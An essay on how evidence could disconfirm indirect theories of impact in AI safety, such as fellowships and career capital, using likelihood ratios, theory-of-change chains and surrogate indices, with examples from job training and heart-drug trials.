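# What evidence could disconfirm an indirect theory of impact in AI safety

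## What an indirect theory of impact claims, and why it is hard to test

AI safety is the field of research, policy and advocacy that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. In this field, a "theory of impact" is an account of how a piece of work will make such harm less likely. In a direct theory of impact, the work itself lowers the risk. For example, an engineer at an AI company fixes a security flaw, which immediately makes the company's model harder to steal. An indirect theory of impact is the claim that work will reduce AI risk later, through other people, institutions or positions that it helps to create. For example, a summer school for future researchers makes no AI system safer that summer, so the case for it depends on what its students will do years later.

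Direct and indirect theories of impact differ in degree, because nearly all work affects the world through somebody else's decision. Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, described research as producing "assets" (technical solutions, but also trusted advisers, connections and credibility) that later help a general or a chief executive to decide well. He guessed that perhaps 80% of the value of research on governing AI comes from assets other than the written answer. On that view, a single paper has both a direct and an indirect theory of impact, and the indirect one accounts for most of its value. A job can also have both. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, wrote that he was joining the AI company Anthropic to help design the intended character of its model Claude, and that he expected to learn a great deal there even if he did not stay.

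A good deal of money goes to work with an indirect theory of impact. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has a capacity building team, which funds work to increase the number, skill or influence of people working on AI risk. The team gave away over $150 million in 2025, according to *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026) by Asya Bergal, a member of the team.

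### Four common forms

Training is the most familiar form of indirect work. MATS, a 12-week research programme in Berkeley and London that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, says it aims to "help grow the next generation of researchers" who can deal with the problems of increasingly capable AI. In a retrospective on its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS described its route to impact as scholars going on to work on AI safety at existing organisations or founding new ones. The appeal is that an hour spent this way "can enable many hours of direct work", as 80,000 Hours puts it in *AI safety fieldbuilding*.

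Dafoe gave the classic statement of another form of indirect theory, in which a community prepares so that decision-makers will turn to it in a crisis. He thought any plan for the international control of AI written many years ahead was almost certain to fail. He therefore saw the useful early work as building competence, capacity and credibility, "so that when the time comes, we are in position".

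Other people take a job at an AI company in order to have influence there later. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, quotes an anonymous adviser who made this case with a rough calculation. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more person working on AI capabilities adds something like 1/6,000 to that effort. The adviser weighed this against the benefit of having a safety-minded person in a better position "to shape norms and organisational decisions" closer to the critical period. But 80,000 Hours itself advises that wanting to influence a company's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to join, though it can be a bonus.

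The same article more warmly endorses the fourth form, career capital, which is the stock of skills, contacts and credentials that a person can use in later jobs. 80,000 Hours holds that early in a career it can be more important than direct impact, because a junior employee does little good directly and has many years left to use what she gains. Unlike influence inside one company, career capital can move with a person to a new job. But it is useful only if she has time to use it, and when introducing an interview with its co-founder Benjamin Todd, recorded in May 2026, 80,000 Hours advised people to weigh their career stage against the urgency of the risks.

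### How the claims escape testing

All four forms put the payoff at a distance, and few of the people who hold them name a date. MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, is an exception. He was writing about student groups in effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He assumed that the typical member is 20 years old and needs three years to start contributing meaningfully to AI safety, so the earliest contributions would begin in 2028. Others give the date as "crunch time", but disagree about when that is. Thomas Woodside, commenting in June 2022 in the forum thread *Is the time crunch for AI Safety Movement Building now?*, thought that if powerful AI was near, the crunch for movement building had already passed, and added that it was "really not obvious when exactly" crunch time would be. The more recent 80,000 Hours page *What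 should you do next?* tells staff at the leading AI companies that they have "influence that may disappear soon", which puts the moment at roughly now. Until the chosen date passes, supporters and doubters alike expect a lack of results.

The word "matter" is also loose, as Dafoe's own historical comparison shows. In 1945–46 American officials and scientists tried to bring nuclear weapons under international control. Dafoe credits the most serious plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, to the technical brilliance of people like Vannevar Bush and Robert Oppenheimer, and adds that Bernard Baruch later distorted it and argued for it poorly. The scientists were in position and shaped the plan, but no agreement followed and the arms race went ahead. Both someone who had predicted in 1940 that physicists would "matter" and someone who had denied it could claim to have been right.

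A recent case has the same ambiguity. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported that OpenAI brought in two main outside groups to analyse the breach, including Redwood Research, a safety organisation that Coefficient Giving helped to start and still funds. The prediction came true if "matter" means that a company asks for help in an emergency, but the invitation alone is weak evidence that the risk of catastrophe fell.

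There can be good reasons for this kind of vagueness. Dafoe left the future role of his community open because he believed that nobody could foresee the situation it would face. MacAskill, writing about improving a movement's culture rather than its size, said that "metrics don't fit very well". Both may be right, but the vagueness means that a reader cannot tell what failure would look like.

Even a precise claim with a date is hard to test, because a theory of impact compares the world with the work to the counterfactual world without it, and we can observe only one of them. Marius Hobbhahn founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, after taking part in MATS. In its call for applicants for summer 2026, MATS quotes him as saying that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". He is better placed to judge this than anyone. But according to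 Bergal's account of his career, he was doing AI safety research on a grant before he joined the programme, so he was already on his way into the field. Somebody else might also have founded a similar organisation if he had not.

Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, made a comparable statement to Smith that safety infrastructure like Redwood clearly would not exist without philanthropic support. That is plausible, but the counterfactual that bears on risk is whether OpenAI would have found another competent investigator for the breach. Carlsmith handled the problem by imagining the current AI landscape with and without Anthropic, and felt worse about the version without it. He presented this only as a judgement and said he was less sure than he would like to be. 80,000 Hours thinks replaceability, the question of who would have done a job otherwise, is usually too hard to model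 to count as an important factor.

### When an observation counts against a claim

An observation counts against a claim only if it is less probable when the claim is true than when it is false. For example, a gardener can't learn from bare soil in December whether the bulbs beneath it are alive, because the soil would be bare either way. By May, live bulbs would probably have sprouted, so bare soil is evidence that they are dead.

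The likelihood ratio puts a number on this:

likelihood ratio = (probability of the observation if the claim is true) ÷ (probability of the observation if the claim is false)

The updated odds that a claim is true are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. A ratio well above 1 supports the claim, and one well below 1 counts against it. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, even if the observation seemed striking.

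The probabilities below illustrate what supporters and skeptics of the claim "this community will matter later" each expect to see this year. They are invented, but numbers much further apart would be hard to defend.

| Observation this year | Probability if the community will matter later | Probability if it will not | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Membership grows | 80% | 75% | 1.07 |
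| Several members get jobs at AI companies | 85% | 80% | 1.06 |
| No government asks for its advice | 70% | 75% | 0.93 |

Interest in AI is rising, so communities around it grow whether or not they will ever be useful. AI companies are hiring, so members get jobs. Governments have not asked, but a supporter never said they would this year. Someone who starts with 50% confidence in the theory and sees all three observations, treating them as independent, ends at about 51%.

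"Will not matter" also covers two different outcomes. The community could have no effect, or it could backfire by increasing the risk it was meant to reduce, for instance because its members speed up the development of dangerous systems. A community that is backfiring would also grow and place its members in companies, possibly faster than a useful one. Growth and placements, the signs that supporters most often cite, therefore do little to show whether the community is helping or backfiring.

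A more specific claim is easier to test. Suppose a supporter predicts that when an AI company next suffers a serious breach, it will ask this community to help investigate. Suppose also, again with invented numbers, that the chance of such a request is 80% if the community will matter later and 20% if it will not. A breach without a request then has a likelihood ratio of 20/80, or one quarter, so someone who gave the community a 50% chance of mattering later should lower that to 20%.

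The supporter may reply that the test was unfair because the company's lawyers kept all outsiders away. This reply relies on an auxiliary assumption, a further belief needed to derive the prediction from the claim. When the prediction fails, the assumption may be false rather than the claim. Here the assumption was that companies in trouble look outside for help. Every prediction needs such assumptions, a difficulty that occupied the philosophers of science Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos, and the reply may well be correct. But doubt about the assumption weakens the test, by an amount one can calculate. Suppose the supporter had given the assumption only a 50% chance of holding, and that where it fails, a useful community is no more likely to get a request than a useless one. The probability of a request given the claim is then halfway between 80% and 20%, which is 50%. A breach without a request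 now has a ratio of 50/80, and the person who started at 50% drops only to about 38%. The less likely the assumptions are to hold, the less one can learn about the claim from either a failed prediction or a successful one.

Claims about influence inside a company assume that an employee will still want to use her influence when the time comes. 80,000 Hours reports that some people it consulted warned against these jobs because colleagues can change a person's views for reasons she would not endorse, and that high pay makes it hard for some to leave.

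### Untested, untestable and false

"Untested", "untestable" and "false" are easy to confuse. A claim is untested if someone could check it but nobody has. MacAskill's three-year lag is checkable, because anyone could follow a group of student members and record when they begin to contribute. A claim is untestable, for practical purposes, if every observation available before the decision has a likelihood ratio close to 1. "This community will matter later" is untestable in that way as it stands. A claim is false if it doesn't match the world, whether or not anyone can find out.

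Showing that an indirect theory of impact is untestable therefore doesn't show that it is wrong, since the community may still turn out to be decisive. Nor does the lack of a refutation support the theory, since no one was in a position to refute it. Whether the claim can be tested depends on how it is worded and when someone asks, and better wording can often make it testable. Waiting for the crisis would also make it testable, but by then a donor will have missed the chance to fund the community or something else.

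### What this means for donors and for people choosing a career

Evidence with a likelihood ratio near 1 barely changes anyone's beliefs. One donor might start out 30% confident in a training programme and another 90%, and after five years of positive annual reports they would still be at about 30% and 90%. Each is in effect relying on a first impression or on trust in the people who run the programme. That trust may be deserved, but neither donor has learned whether the programme works. Bergal writes that she has no rigorous method for comparing capacity building with direct work and that one could make various plausible cases. She nonetheless thinks that many of the marginal hires at large technical and policy organisations would do more good by starting a top capacity-building organisation or joining one early.

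80,000 Hours believes that the overwhelming majority of roles at the leading AI companies probably speed up the arrival of very powerful systems, and that this may be the main effect of the work. A person who takes such a role to gain influence later accepts that harm now for a benefit she cannot yet check. 80,000 Hours is wary of the argument that later influence makes the harm worthwhile, because people can use this argument to justify unethical actions, but it does not say the argument is always wrong.

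A person can sincerely believe an indirect claim, and for good reasons, yet word it so that nothing in the next five years will show her if she is wrong. Some people do commit in advance, at least in part, to what would make them change course. Before he started at Anthropic, Carlsmith wrote that he hoped to keep doing roughly as much public writing as he wanted, and that he would treat finding otherwise as a strong reason to leave. The condition concerns his writing, not his effect on AI risk, but he will be able to tell whether it holds.

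## Writing the claim as a chain of steps that can each fail

The claim "this community will matter later" connects something that exists today to a distant benefit without stating the steps in between. Writing out those steps makes parts of the claim testable years before the benefit arrives, because each step has its own date and can turn out to be false. People who evaluate aid, health and social programmes have long done this, and they call the written account a theory of change. It lists the expected results in order and, as the Government of Canada's *Theory-Based Approaches to Evaluation* explains, adds the mechanisms, assumptions and risks behind them.

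### Working backwards from the outcome

The procedure works backwards from the intended outcome. De Silva, Breuer and colleagues (2014), in *Theory of Change*, describe how they used it to plan trials of mental health care in poorer countries. Doctors, nurses and others meet in a workshop and first agree on the real-world change they want. They then work out the preconditions, things that do not exist yet but must exist before the change can happen.

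An indirect theory of impact should therefore start with the late outcome and the latest date by which it must happen. "By the end of 2035, someone we trained stops an AI company from releasing a dangerous system" is much better than "AI goes better", because on 1 January 2036 it will be either true or false. The evaluator John Mayne wrote in *Theory of Change Analysis* (2017) that theories of change frequently omit realistic timing.

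The next step is to ask what must happen just before the outcome, then what must happen before that, and so on back to the present. RESYST's *Theory of Change*, a guide for people evaluating health programmes, calls this backwards mapping. Someone who starts from a decision to release an AI system has to ask who makes such decisions and why they would listen to a graduate of a training course. If they worked forwards from the course instead, they might stop at the graduates' jobs and never ask those questions.

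Each step then needs to be stated as a claim that could prove false. One of the trials that De Silva and colleagues describe tested whether ordinary women in India and Pakistan could counsel mothers with depression. The researchers measured whether the counsellors had acquired the necessary skills, rather than just counting how many had attended the training. De Silva and colleagues also recommend deciding in advance how much change each step requires.

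Vague wording is easy to miss, even for an expert. Mayne expected to learn little from going back to his own published theory of change for a programme that taught mothers about child nutrition. But he realised that one step, "mothers with young children reached", could mean that mothers had heard about the training, been invited to it, or come to at least the first session. The phrase "fellows placed in AI safety" is vague in the same way, since it could cover both a three-month contract and a permanent job.

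The last step is to list the assumptions behind each link. Mayne defines these as events or conditions that almost always have to occur for the link to work. In the nutrition programme, mothers might learn everything on the course but change nothing at home, so Mayne's *Théories du changement* (2017) lists the assumption that husbands and mothers-in-law let the mothers decide what the children eat. Mayne calls an assumption "at risk" when, for example, it requires a local government to do something it has never done and that nobody is encouraging it to do. The assumption that an AI company will delay a profitable product because an employee objects looks similarly at risk.

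*Theory-Based Evaluation*, a review of ten years of such evaluations, cites Carol Weiss's finding that many programmes' theories of change were "simplistic, partial, or even downright wrong" and rested only on the assumptions and reasoning of the people running them. For example, some health campaigns relied on better knowledge to change people's attitudes and then their behaviour, a theory that researchers had already discredited. People who run a course on the arguments about AI risk rely on a similar theory if they expect graduates to act on those arguments years later, at some personal sacrifice.

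### Gathering evidence link by link

A theory of change shows where to look for evidence, and contribution analysis, Mayne's best-known method, is a procedure for gathering it. As he describes it in *Contribution Analysis* (2008), the evaluator checks whether the expected results occurred, whether the assumptions held, and what else could have produced the results. She then writes up the case that the programme contributed, identifies the weakest links in that case, and looks for more evidence there.

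Mayne also distinguishes between results that a programme controls, those it influences through direct contact with people, and those it influences only indirectly. He accepts that an evaluator can sometimes leave the last group unmeasured. For example, once a programme has vaccinated people, she can assume that they are immune, because earlier programmes have established that link. De Silva and colleagues likewise describe a "ceiling of accountability", the point beyond which a project stops measuring outcomes and accepting responsibility for them.

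That is reasonable for vaccines, but capacity building in AI safety has no comparable track record to rely on. If a training programme only counts the jobs its graduates get, it doesn't measure the later steps that a skeptic doubts.

Contribution analysis has limits too. *Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis* (Nielsen and Lemire, 2026), a review of the method, explains that Mayne deliberately avoided arguing from a counterfactual because he thought it impossible to isolate a complex programme from its surroundings. The method can therefore support the conclusion that a fellowship helped, but it can't show how much, which a donor choosing between the fellowship and a research grant also needs to know. It is also expensive. Nielsen and Lemire quote two practitioners who could not promise a rigorous analysis of "more than a few causal issues". An evaluator with a limited budget should therefore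 spend it on the links most likely to fail.

### Taking the multiplier argument apart

Bergal gives a short version of the multiplier argument, a common case for capacity building. You could spend a little time on direct work, or spend the same time getting an equally talented friend to do direct work for the rest of his life. The second choice almost doubles your lifetime impact, because it adds a whole career to your own.

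Bergal calls this the "naive" case and says it depends on two premises, one about the value of the direct work you give up and the other about how easily you can move people as able as you. The gain shrinks quickly if either premise is too optimistic. Suppose it takes half your career to move one friend, who turns out to be half as productive as you. The total is half a career of your own work plus the equivalent of half a career from him, which is what you would have achieved alone.

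Most of Bergal's evidence concerns the second premise and comes from her team's surveys and from individual stories. She supports the first premise with her own intuitions and those of some colleagues. But the argument also needs several steps that are only implicit in the short version.

The multiplier assumes that the friend would not have entered the field anyway. Two of the people Bergal quotes describe something closer to a head start. Catherine Brewer, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, guesses that knowing people in Oxford who already thought about AI safety sped her up by "like six months or something", though it also led her to a summer fellowship. Her colleague Julian Hazell says he would probably have found his way into the field regardless, but a grant and a fellowship made him useful much sooner. Six months is one-sixtieth of a 30-year career, so a head start of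 that length is worth far less than the multiplier suggests. If only the next five years matter, six months is a tenth of that time.

The argument also assumes that the friend stays and that his previous career was less valuable. One commenter on Bergal's post objected to the second assumption, asking why someone with a decade's experience feeding the homeless should switch to AI safety.

Next, the friend's direct work has to reduce the risk. Another commenter thought most current alignment work (research on making AI systems do what people intend) is useless, as most work in any field is. On this view, most of the benefit comes from helping people understand what is happening with AI.

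Finally, the work has to come in time. A commenter who expected very powerful AI in 2028 guessed that perhaps half of people entering the field in the coming year would always lag behind the best AI systems at research. Bergal replied to a similar worry that many people do useful work within a year of getting involved, including some university students. Her claim is the easiest link in the chain to check, provided someone first defines "useful".

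### An invented fellowship

Suppose a fellowship trains 100 people a year at a cost of $5 million, or $50,000 each. Its directors claim that by the end of 2035 the fellows who start in 2027 will have changed decisions that affect the risk of an AI catastrophe. Working backwards from that outcome gives five links. The table shows an invented probability for each link, assuming that all the earlier links have held.

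| Link | What must be true of a fellow | Probability | Expected number left out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enters | She takes a job in AI safety and would not have done so without the fellowship | 0.5 | 50 |
| Stays | She keeps working on AI safety | 0.6 | 30 |
| Reaches | She gets a post where people decide whether to build or release AI systems | 0.4 | 12 |
| Acts | She argues for the safer option when doing so could cost her money, standing or her job | 0.5 | 6 |
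| Changes | Her organisation chooses the safer option, and would not have done so without her | 0.3 | 1.8 |

The probability that a given fellow changes a decision is

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.018

So the directors should expect about 1.8 such fellows from each year's class, at a cost of about $2.8 million each. Whether that is worth the money depends on how much one changed decision reduces the risk.

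Each link also has assumptions. The fourth, for example, assumes that a dangerous decision comes up while the fellow holds her post, and that she hears about it early enough to object. The fifth assumes that her organisation's leaders still listen to their staff at that point.

Suppose the directors prove that every fellow entered AI safety because of the fellowship. The first probability rises from 0.5 to 1, and the product only doubles, to 0.036. But if they learn that every fellow would have entered anyway, the product falls to zero, whatever the other four probabilities are. Evidence about an early link can therefore refute the claim far more strongly than it can confirm it. Confirming a link divides the product by that link's probability, so the product rises only a little if the link already looked likely.

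Even if the first two steps were certain, the product would be only 0.06. A skeptic could therefore accept years of excellent recruitment and retention figures from the fellowship and still expect 94 of every 100 fellows to change nothing.

In practice a link rarely fails completely. Within a year or two, the directors might find that the fellowship made the difference for 10% of fellows instead of 50%. The product would then be 0.0036, and the cost of each fellow who changes a decision would rise to about $14 million, which is a serious setback.

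### How the chain can mislead

Supporters can spoil the test by adding a new route to impact after the first one fails. If all the fellows would have entered the field anyway, a supporter might reply that the fellowship still got them there sooner. Hazell's story suggests that such effects are real, but getting people there sooner is a different claim with its own probabilities. Similarly, in the comments on Bergal's post, one person worried that newcomers would fall behind AI at research, and another replied that very little of the impact of people in AI safety comes from their research. The second person may have believed this all along. But if supporters move from research to policy to public communication as each is challenged, no test can disconfirm the claim.

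The remedy is to write down every route at the start. Suppose the directors had included the head start and given it a 0.008 chance of changing a decision for each fellow who would have entered anyway. Half of the fellows are in that group, so the total for the average fellow is 0.018 + 0.004 = 0.022. If all the fellows turn out to be in that group, the total falls to 0.008, so the failure still counts against the fellowship, though it keeps some value.

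A second mistake is to treat dependent links as independent. Suppose that half of all fellows would speak up even if it harmed them, but that companies tend to promote people who don't make trouble. Among the fellows who reach important posts, perhaps only 20% would speak up. Using 0.2 instead of 0.5 for the fourth link cuts the product to 0.0072. The dependence could also raise the probability, if people determined enough to stay in the field are braver than average. Mayne advises evaluators to merge assumptions that are not really separate, but they also have to estimate each probability given that every earlier step has happened.

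Fellows can also succeed or fail together. Suppose that six of them act. If each has an independent 30% chance of changing a decision, the chance that all six fail is about 12%. But the 30% may instead be the chance that AI companies will listen to any employee at all. Then the chance that all six fail is 70%, although the expected number of successes is still 1.8. In that case, training more fellows would help much less.

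Skeptics can misuse chains too, because almost any plan looks hopeless when split into enough steps. For example, the third link, getting into a post where people make decisions, has a probability of 0.4. A skeptic might split it into applying, getting hired, winning promotion and joining the right meetings. If each step has a probability of 0.8, the product is 0.41, close to the original figure. But 0.6 also sounds like a cautious guess for each step, and it gives a product of 0.13. That cuts the estimate for the whole fellowship by two-thirds, although nobody has learned anything new about it. A good check is to estimate the whole link directly as well, and to look for the mistake if the two estimates differ.

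Long chains deserve some suspicion. *Causal Chain Analysis* (2017), a draft paper on evaluation methods, argues that context influences the links more as a chain grows longer. Mayne's rule of thumb is that a diagram with more than 13 results may be "a mess" rather than a theory of change.

Another flaw in the fellowship's five links is that their product can never fall below zero, so multiplying them can show that the fellowship is useless but never that it is harmful. Bergal acknowledges that capacity building can do harm, for instance by empowering people who make the field worse. Mayne recommends adding any likely side effects to the diagram, and notes that unexpected effects are more often bad than good.

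In the fellowship example, a harmful branch fits most naturally after the third link, where 12 fellows hold important posts. Some of them might make a dangerous release more likely, perhaps by reassuring colleagues who would otherwise have objected. If one in ten does this, and each does as much harm as a successful fellow does good, the expected harm cancels the good done by 1.2 successful fellows, and the net benefit falls from 1.8 to 0.6. If two in ten do, the net benefit is −0.6, so the fellowship does more harm than good.

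## Choosing early signs that bear on the late outcome

The directors of the hypothetical fellowship predict a result in 2035, but a donor has to decide long before then whether to fund the next class. She needs a leading indicator, something she can observe early that should differ depending on whether the later payoff is coming. The likelihood ratio is a better guide to what is worth measuring than ease of counting, which tends to determine what programmes report.

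### Two indicators for the same link

The first link in the fellowship's chain is that fellows take jobs in AI safety that they would not have taken otherwise. The directors think this is true of 50 in every 100 fellows. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 0.5 probability that the directors are roughly right, and otherwise expects the fellowship to make almost no difference to who enters the field. (The 0.5 is her confidence in the directors' claim, and matches the share of fellows only by coincidence.) She considers two indicators, both invented for this example.

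Indicator A is that at least 70% of fellows hold a safety job after two years. The probability of this is 0.9 if the directors are right and still 0.8 if they are wrong, because the field is hiring and the fellows were promising before they applied.

Indicator B compares fellows with near-miss applicants, the people the fellowship only just rejected. It is met if the share of fellows with safety jobs is at least 15 percentage points higher than the share of near misses with safety jobs. The probability of this is 0.8 if the directors are right and 0.2 if they are wrong. A hiring boom helps both groups, so it does little to widen the gap between them.

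The donor's prior odds are 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1, so her new odds equal the likelihood ratio. She converts odds to a probability by dividing them by one plus the odds. If indicator A comes true, for example, the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125, and her new probability is 1.125 ÷ 2.125 = 0.53.

| Result | Likelihood ratio | New probability that the link holds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A comes true | 0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125 | 0.53 |
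| A fails | 0.1 ÷ 0.2 = 0.5 | 0.33 |
| B comes true | 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 | 0.80 |
| B fails | 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25 | 0.20 |

Indicator A will probably come true whoever is right, so the donor learns little when it does. She would learn more from a failure, because if fewer than 70% of fellows find safety jobs while employers are hiring, something has probably gone wrong. But she should expect a failure only 15% of the time. Averaged over both results, A moves her probability by 0.05 and B moves it by 0.30, which makes B six times as informative by this measure.

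A skeptic could dispute the probabilities for B. He may think the fellowship's selectors are good at spotting people who would have succeeded anyway, so fellows would beat near misses even if the fellowship taught them nothing. If he puts the probability of B at 0.5 when the directors are wrong, a success on B raises his confidence that they are right only from 0.5 to 0.62. Chance could also produce a gap if there are few near misses to compare. These are good reasons to improve the comparison, but B is still better than A even on the skeptic's numbers.

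### When an early outcome can replace a late one

Indicators A and B bear on one link. Evaluators often want a surrogate, an early outcome that can replace the late one altogether. In cancer trials, for example, researchers may measure tumour size because measuring survival would take years.

A surrogate has to do more than correlate with the late outcome. In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter condition. Once you know someone's surrogate, knowing whether she received the treatment must not help you to predict her late outcome. In symbols,

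P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

where Y is the late outcome, S is the surrogate and W records whether she received the treatment. Later versions also take account of her background before the treatment.

For the fellowship, the surrogate might be holding a safety job after two years. The Prentice condition then requires that, among people with similar backgrounds who hold such jobs, former fellows and non-fellows are equally likely to change an important decision by 2035. The same must be true among people with similar backgrounds who don't hold safety jobs.

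The condition can fail because the treatment affects the late outcome without going through the surrogate. For instance, the fellowship might make graduates more or less willing to challenge a manager without affecting whether they get jobs.

An early sign can also mislead when it and the late outcome share a hidden cause. Suppose determined people find safety jobs without help and are also the ones who later speak up. If the fellowship then places some less determined people in the same jobs, a former fellow's safety job is a weaker sign of later influence than the same job held by someone who found it alone, even though the fellowship did not harm the fellow.

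### The surrogate index

Since no single early outcome is likely to capture every route, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several. Their method needs two groups of people. In one group, researchers know who received the treatment and what happened early on, but not the late outcome. In the other, they know the early and late outcomes but not who was treated. They use the second group to predict the late outcome from the early ones:

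surrogate index = E[Y | S, X]

This is the average late outcome among people with early outcomes S and background X. The researchers then calculate the index for everyone in the first group. If they assigned the treatment at random, the estimated long-term effect is

average index of treated people − average index of untreated people

The fellowship's chain illustrates this with a single surrogate, whether a person has a safety job. A fellow who enters the field has a 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.036 chance of changing a decision. If the fellowship raises the share of people with safety jobs by 50 percentage points, and people without such jobs change nothing, the estimated effect is 0.5 × 0.036 = 0.018 per fellow, the same as the product of the five links. But the 0.036 is a guess. To build a surrogate index, researchers would have to estimate it from the records of people whose careers are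 far enough along to show whether they changed a decision.

The method relies on three assumptions. Unconfoundedness means that treated and untreated people do not differ in any hidden way that affects their outcomes, which random assignment ensures. Surrogacy is the Prentice condition, applied to all the early outcomes together. Comparability means that the early outcomes predict the late one equally well in both groups. Comparability might fail if a safety job in 2018 led to influence more or less often than one in 2029 will.

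The index misses any effect that bypasses the surrogates. Suppose the fellowship also teaches people to trust company leaders too much, and this reduces each fellow's expected contribution by 0.02 decisions, whatever job she holds. The true effect is then 0.018 − 0.02 = −0.002, so the fellowship does slight harm. An index built from the careers of people who never attended it would still give +0.018. An earlier version of *The Surrogate Index* (2024) derives a general formula for this bias, which depends on how much late outcomes differ between treated and untreated people with the same early outcomes. It also proves that if the late outcome has no upper or lower limit, and nobody can put a limit on how large the bypassing effect might be, the data cannot rule out any value for the true effect.

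Researchers also cannot check the surrogacy assumption when they most need it. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work* (2026) notes that they cannot verify the relationship directly without observing the treatment and the late outcome together. Once they can observe both, they no longer need the surrogate for that programme, though they may be able to use it for the next one.

### A job-training programme in California

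Athey and colleagues tested their index on a programme whose long-term results they already knew. Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN) helped welfare recipients in California find work in the late 1980s. In Riverside County, researchers randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, then followed them for nine years. The programme raised the average employment rate over that time by 6.4 percentage points.

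Athey and colleagues then set the later results aside. They used data on 13,725 people in three other places to predict nine-year employment from early employment, earnings and welfare payments, and applied the predictions to Riverside. The table compares their estimates with those from a simpler method, which assumes that the effect seen so far will persist. Effects are in percentage points, and the true figure is 6.4.

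| Quarters of data used | Effect seen so far | Surrogate index estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

After six quarters, the index's estimate was close to the true effect, while the effect observed by then was almost twice as large as the true one. Riverside had urged people to take any job, which produced a large early gain that later shrank. A fellowship that hurries people into their first safety job could produce the same pattern.

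This is an impressive result, but the conditions were favourable. The index was predicting average employment over all 36 quarters, which included the first six. The researchers also knew that six quarters was enough only because they had data from the other thirty. Someone who had stopped after one quarter would have estimated an effect of 1.1 points.

The full data also made it possible to test the assumptions. Surrogacy failed with only three quarters of early outcomes, because being in the treatment group still helped to predict later employment, but with six quarters group membership no longer helped. The evidence for comparability was weaker. People in Riverside and elsewhere who had the same outcomes in the first six quarters differed by about one percentage point in later employment, more than chance would easily explain.

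Without the surrogacy assumption, the same six quarters of data are compatible with any effect between −18.6 and +12.4 percentage points, so they do not settle whether the programme helped.

### Nine trials with known long-run results

One success in California doesn't show how the index performs in general. *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) tested it on nine randomised trials in poorer countries, of programmes including cash grants, deworming pills and psychotherapy for depressed mothers. The trials followed people for 5 to 20 years.

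For each trial, Bernard and colleagues first calculated the true long-term effect from the data. They then removed the late outcomes, built a surrogate index from the control group, and used it to estimate the effect again. They repeated this with ten versions of the method and compared the estimates with the true effects.

All ten versions gave estimates that were too low on average, by 0.05 to 0.07 standard deviations, although for some versions the shortfall could have been due to chance. The average true effect was 0.105 standard deviations, so the index estimates were typically about half the true effect or less.

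Bernard and colleagues suggest two reasons why the estimates are too low. The first is that some surrogates are missing. Deworming, for example, might raise a child's later income by improving her schooling, which the researchers measured, and her social skills, which they did not. Leaving out social skills would then make the estimate too low. The second is that statistical predictions tend to be too close to the average, which shrinks the estimated difference between treated and untreated people.

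Surprisingly, an index that predicted the late outcome well in the control group did not give noticeably less biased estimates of the programme's effect. A surrogate is useful only if the programme changes it and that change affects the outcome. Family wealth, for example, might predict very well which fellows will become influential, but a donor couldn't use it to measure what the fellowship achieved, because the fellowship doesn't change anyone's family wealth.

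Bernard and colleagues suggest treating the estimate as a lower limit on a programme's benefits. That is reasonable for deworming, where the unmeasured routes probably help too, but not for a fellowship that might backfire, because harm through an unmeasured route would make the estimate too high. They also warn that researchers are more likely to run long follow-ups of programmes they expect to have lasting effects, so the index might do worse for other programmes.

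Some of the trials also show how an early advantage can disappear. In Uganda, grants to groups of young people who wanted to start businesses had clear benefits after two and four years, but most of these had gone after nine years because the control group had caught up. Indicator B would have the same weakness if near misses entered AI safety a few years after the fellows. A second comparison after five years would help distinguish a head start from a lasting difference.

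### When the surrogate improves and more people die

An underestimate could lead a donor to reject a good programme, but a surrogate can also make a harmful treatment look good. The best-known example comes from heart medicine. A heart attack can leave the heart prone to extra beats, which can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that is often fatal. As *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* describes, the extra beats therefore looked like a sound surrogate, and it seemed that a drug that suppressed them should save lives.

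The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in 1987 to find out. According to *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias*, the researchers randomly assigned 1,498 patients with a previous heart attack to flecainide, encainide, or a placebo. The drugs suppressed extra beats. But *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that an interim analysis in 1989 found more patients were dying on the drugs than on the placebo, and the researchers stopped using them. A follow-up trial of another drug also ended early, in 1992, after more patients died.

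The drugs could themselves cause fatal heart rhythms. This effect did not depend on the surrogate, the number of extra beats, and it did more harm than suppressing those beats did good. Doctors who measured only extra beats would have counted every patient whose heartbeat became regular as a success. The researchers discovered the harm because they had a placebo group and counted deaths.

*Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that doctors drew too strong a lesson from CAST when they stopped giving such drugs to people with other kinds of heart disease, whom the trial had not studied. Reversals like the one in CAST are also uncommon in some fields. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts on experiments at online platforms, most of whom thought that short-run and long-run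 effects seldom point in opposite directions. At Netflix, for example, a decision based on two weeks of data would have matched one based on two months in 95% of 200 experiments.

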